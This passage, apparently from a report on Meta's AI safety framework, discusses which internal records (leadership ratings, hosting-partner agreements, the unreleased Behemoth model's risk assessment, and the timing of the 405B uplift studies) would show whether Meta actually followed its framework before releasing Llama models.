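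| The leadership team's decision | A reasoned rating, with any requests for more testing | Approval after the launch was already fixed, or no record |
| Agreements with hosting partners | Terms that let Meta cancel after a bad result | Firm commitments made before the tests ended |
| Behemoth's risk assessment | Work well under way by the planned launch in April 2025 | No assessment by then |

The Behemoth file would be particularly informative. Meta reportedly planned to launch the model in April 2025, so under the framework its staff should have been well into the risk assessment by that spring. Because the model was never released, Meta would not have needed the assessment to defend a release, so a serious one would be good evidence that the company followed the framework even without public scrutiny.

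A record of the leadership team sending a Llama model back for more testing or mitigation would be even better evidence, because it would show that the framework had changed a decision, even if the model was later released. A record containing only approvals would be harder to interpret, because it could result from either safe models or lenient reviewers. Readers would then need the models' scores and the cut-offs to see how close they were.

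The same records would help with the 405B model, though Meta had no published thresholds in 2024. Meta's staff could compare the date the uplift studies ended with the dates the hosting partners signed. If the partners signed first, it would matter whether Meta could still have backed out.

Meta could publish much of this safely, since launch dates and the order of events would not help an attacker. It also has less commercial reason for secrecy than it had in 2025, because Scout and Maverick have been public for 18 months and Meta has moved its main effort to another family of models.
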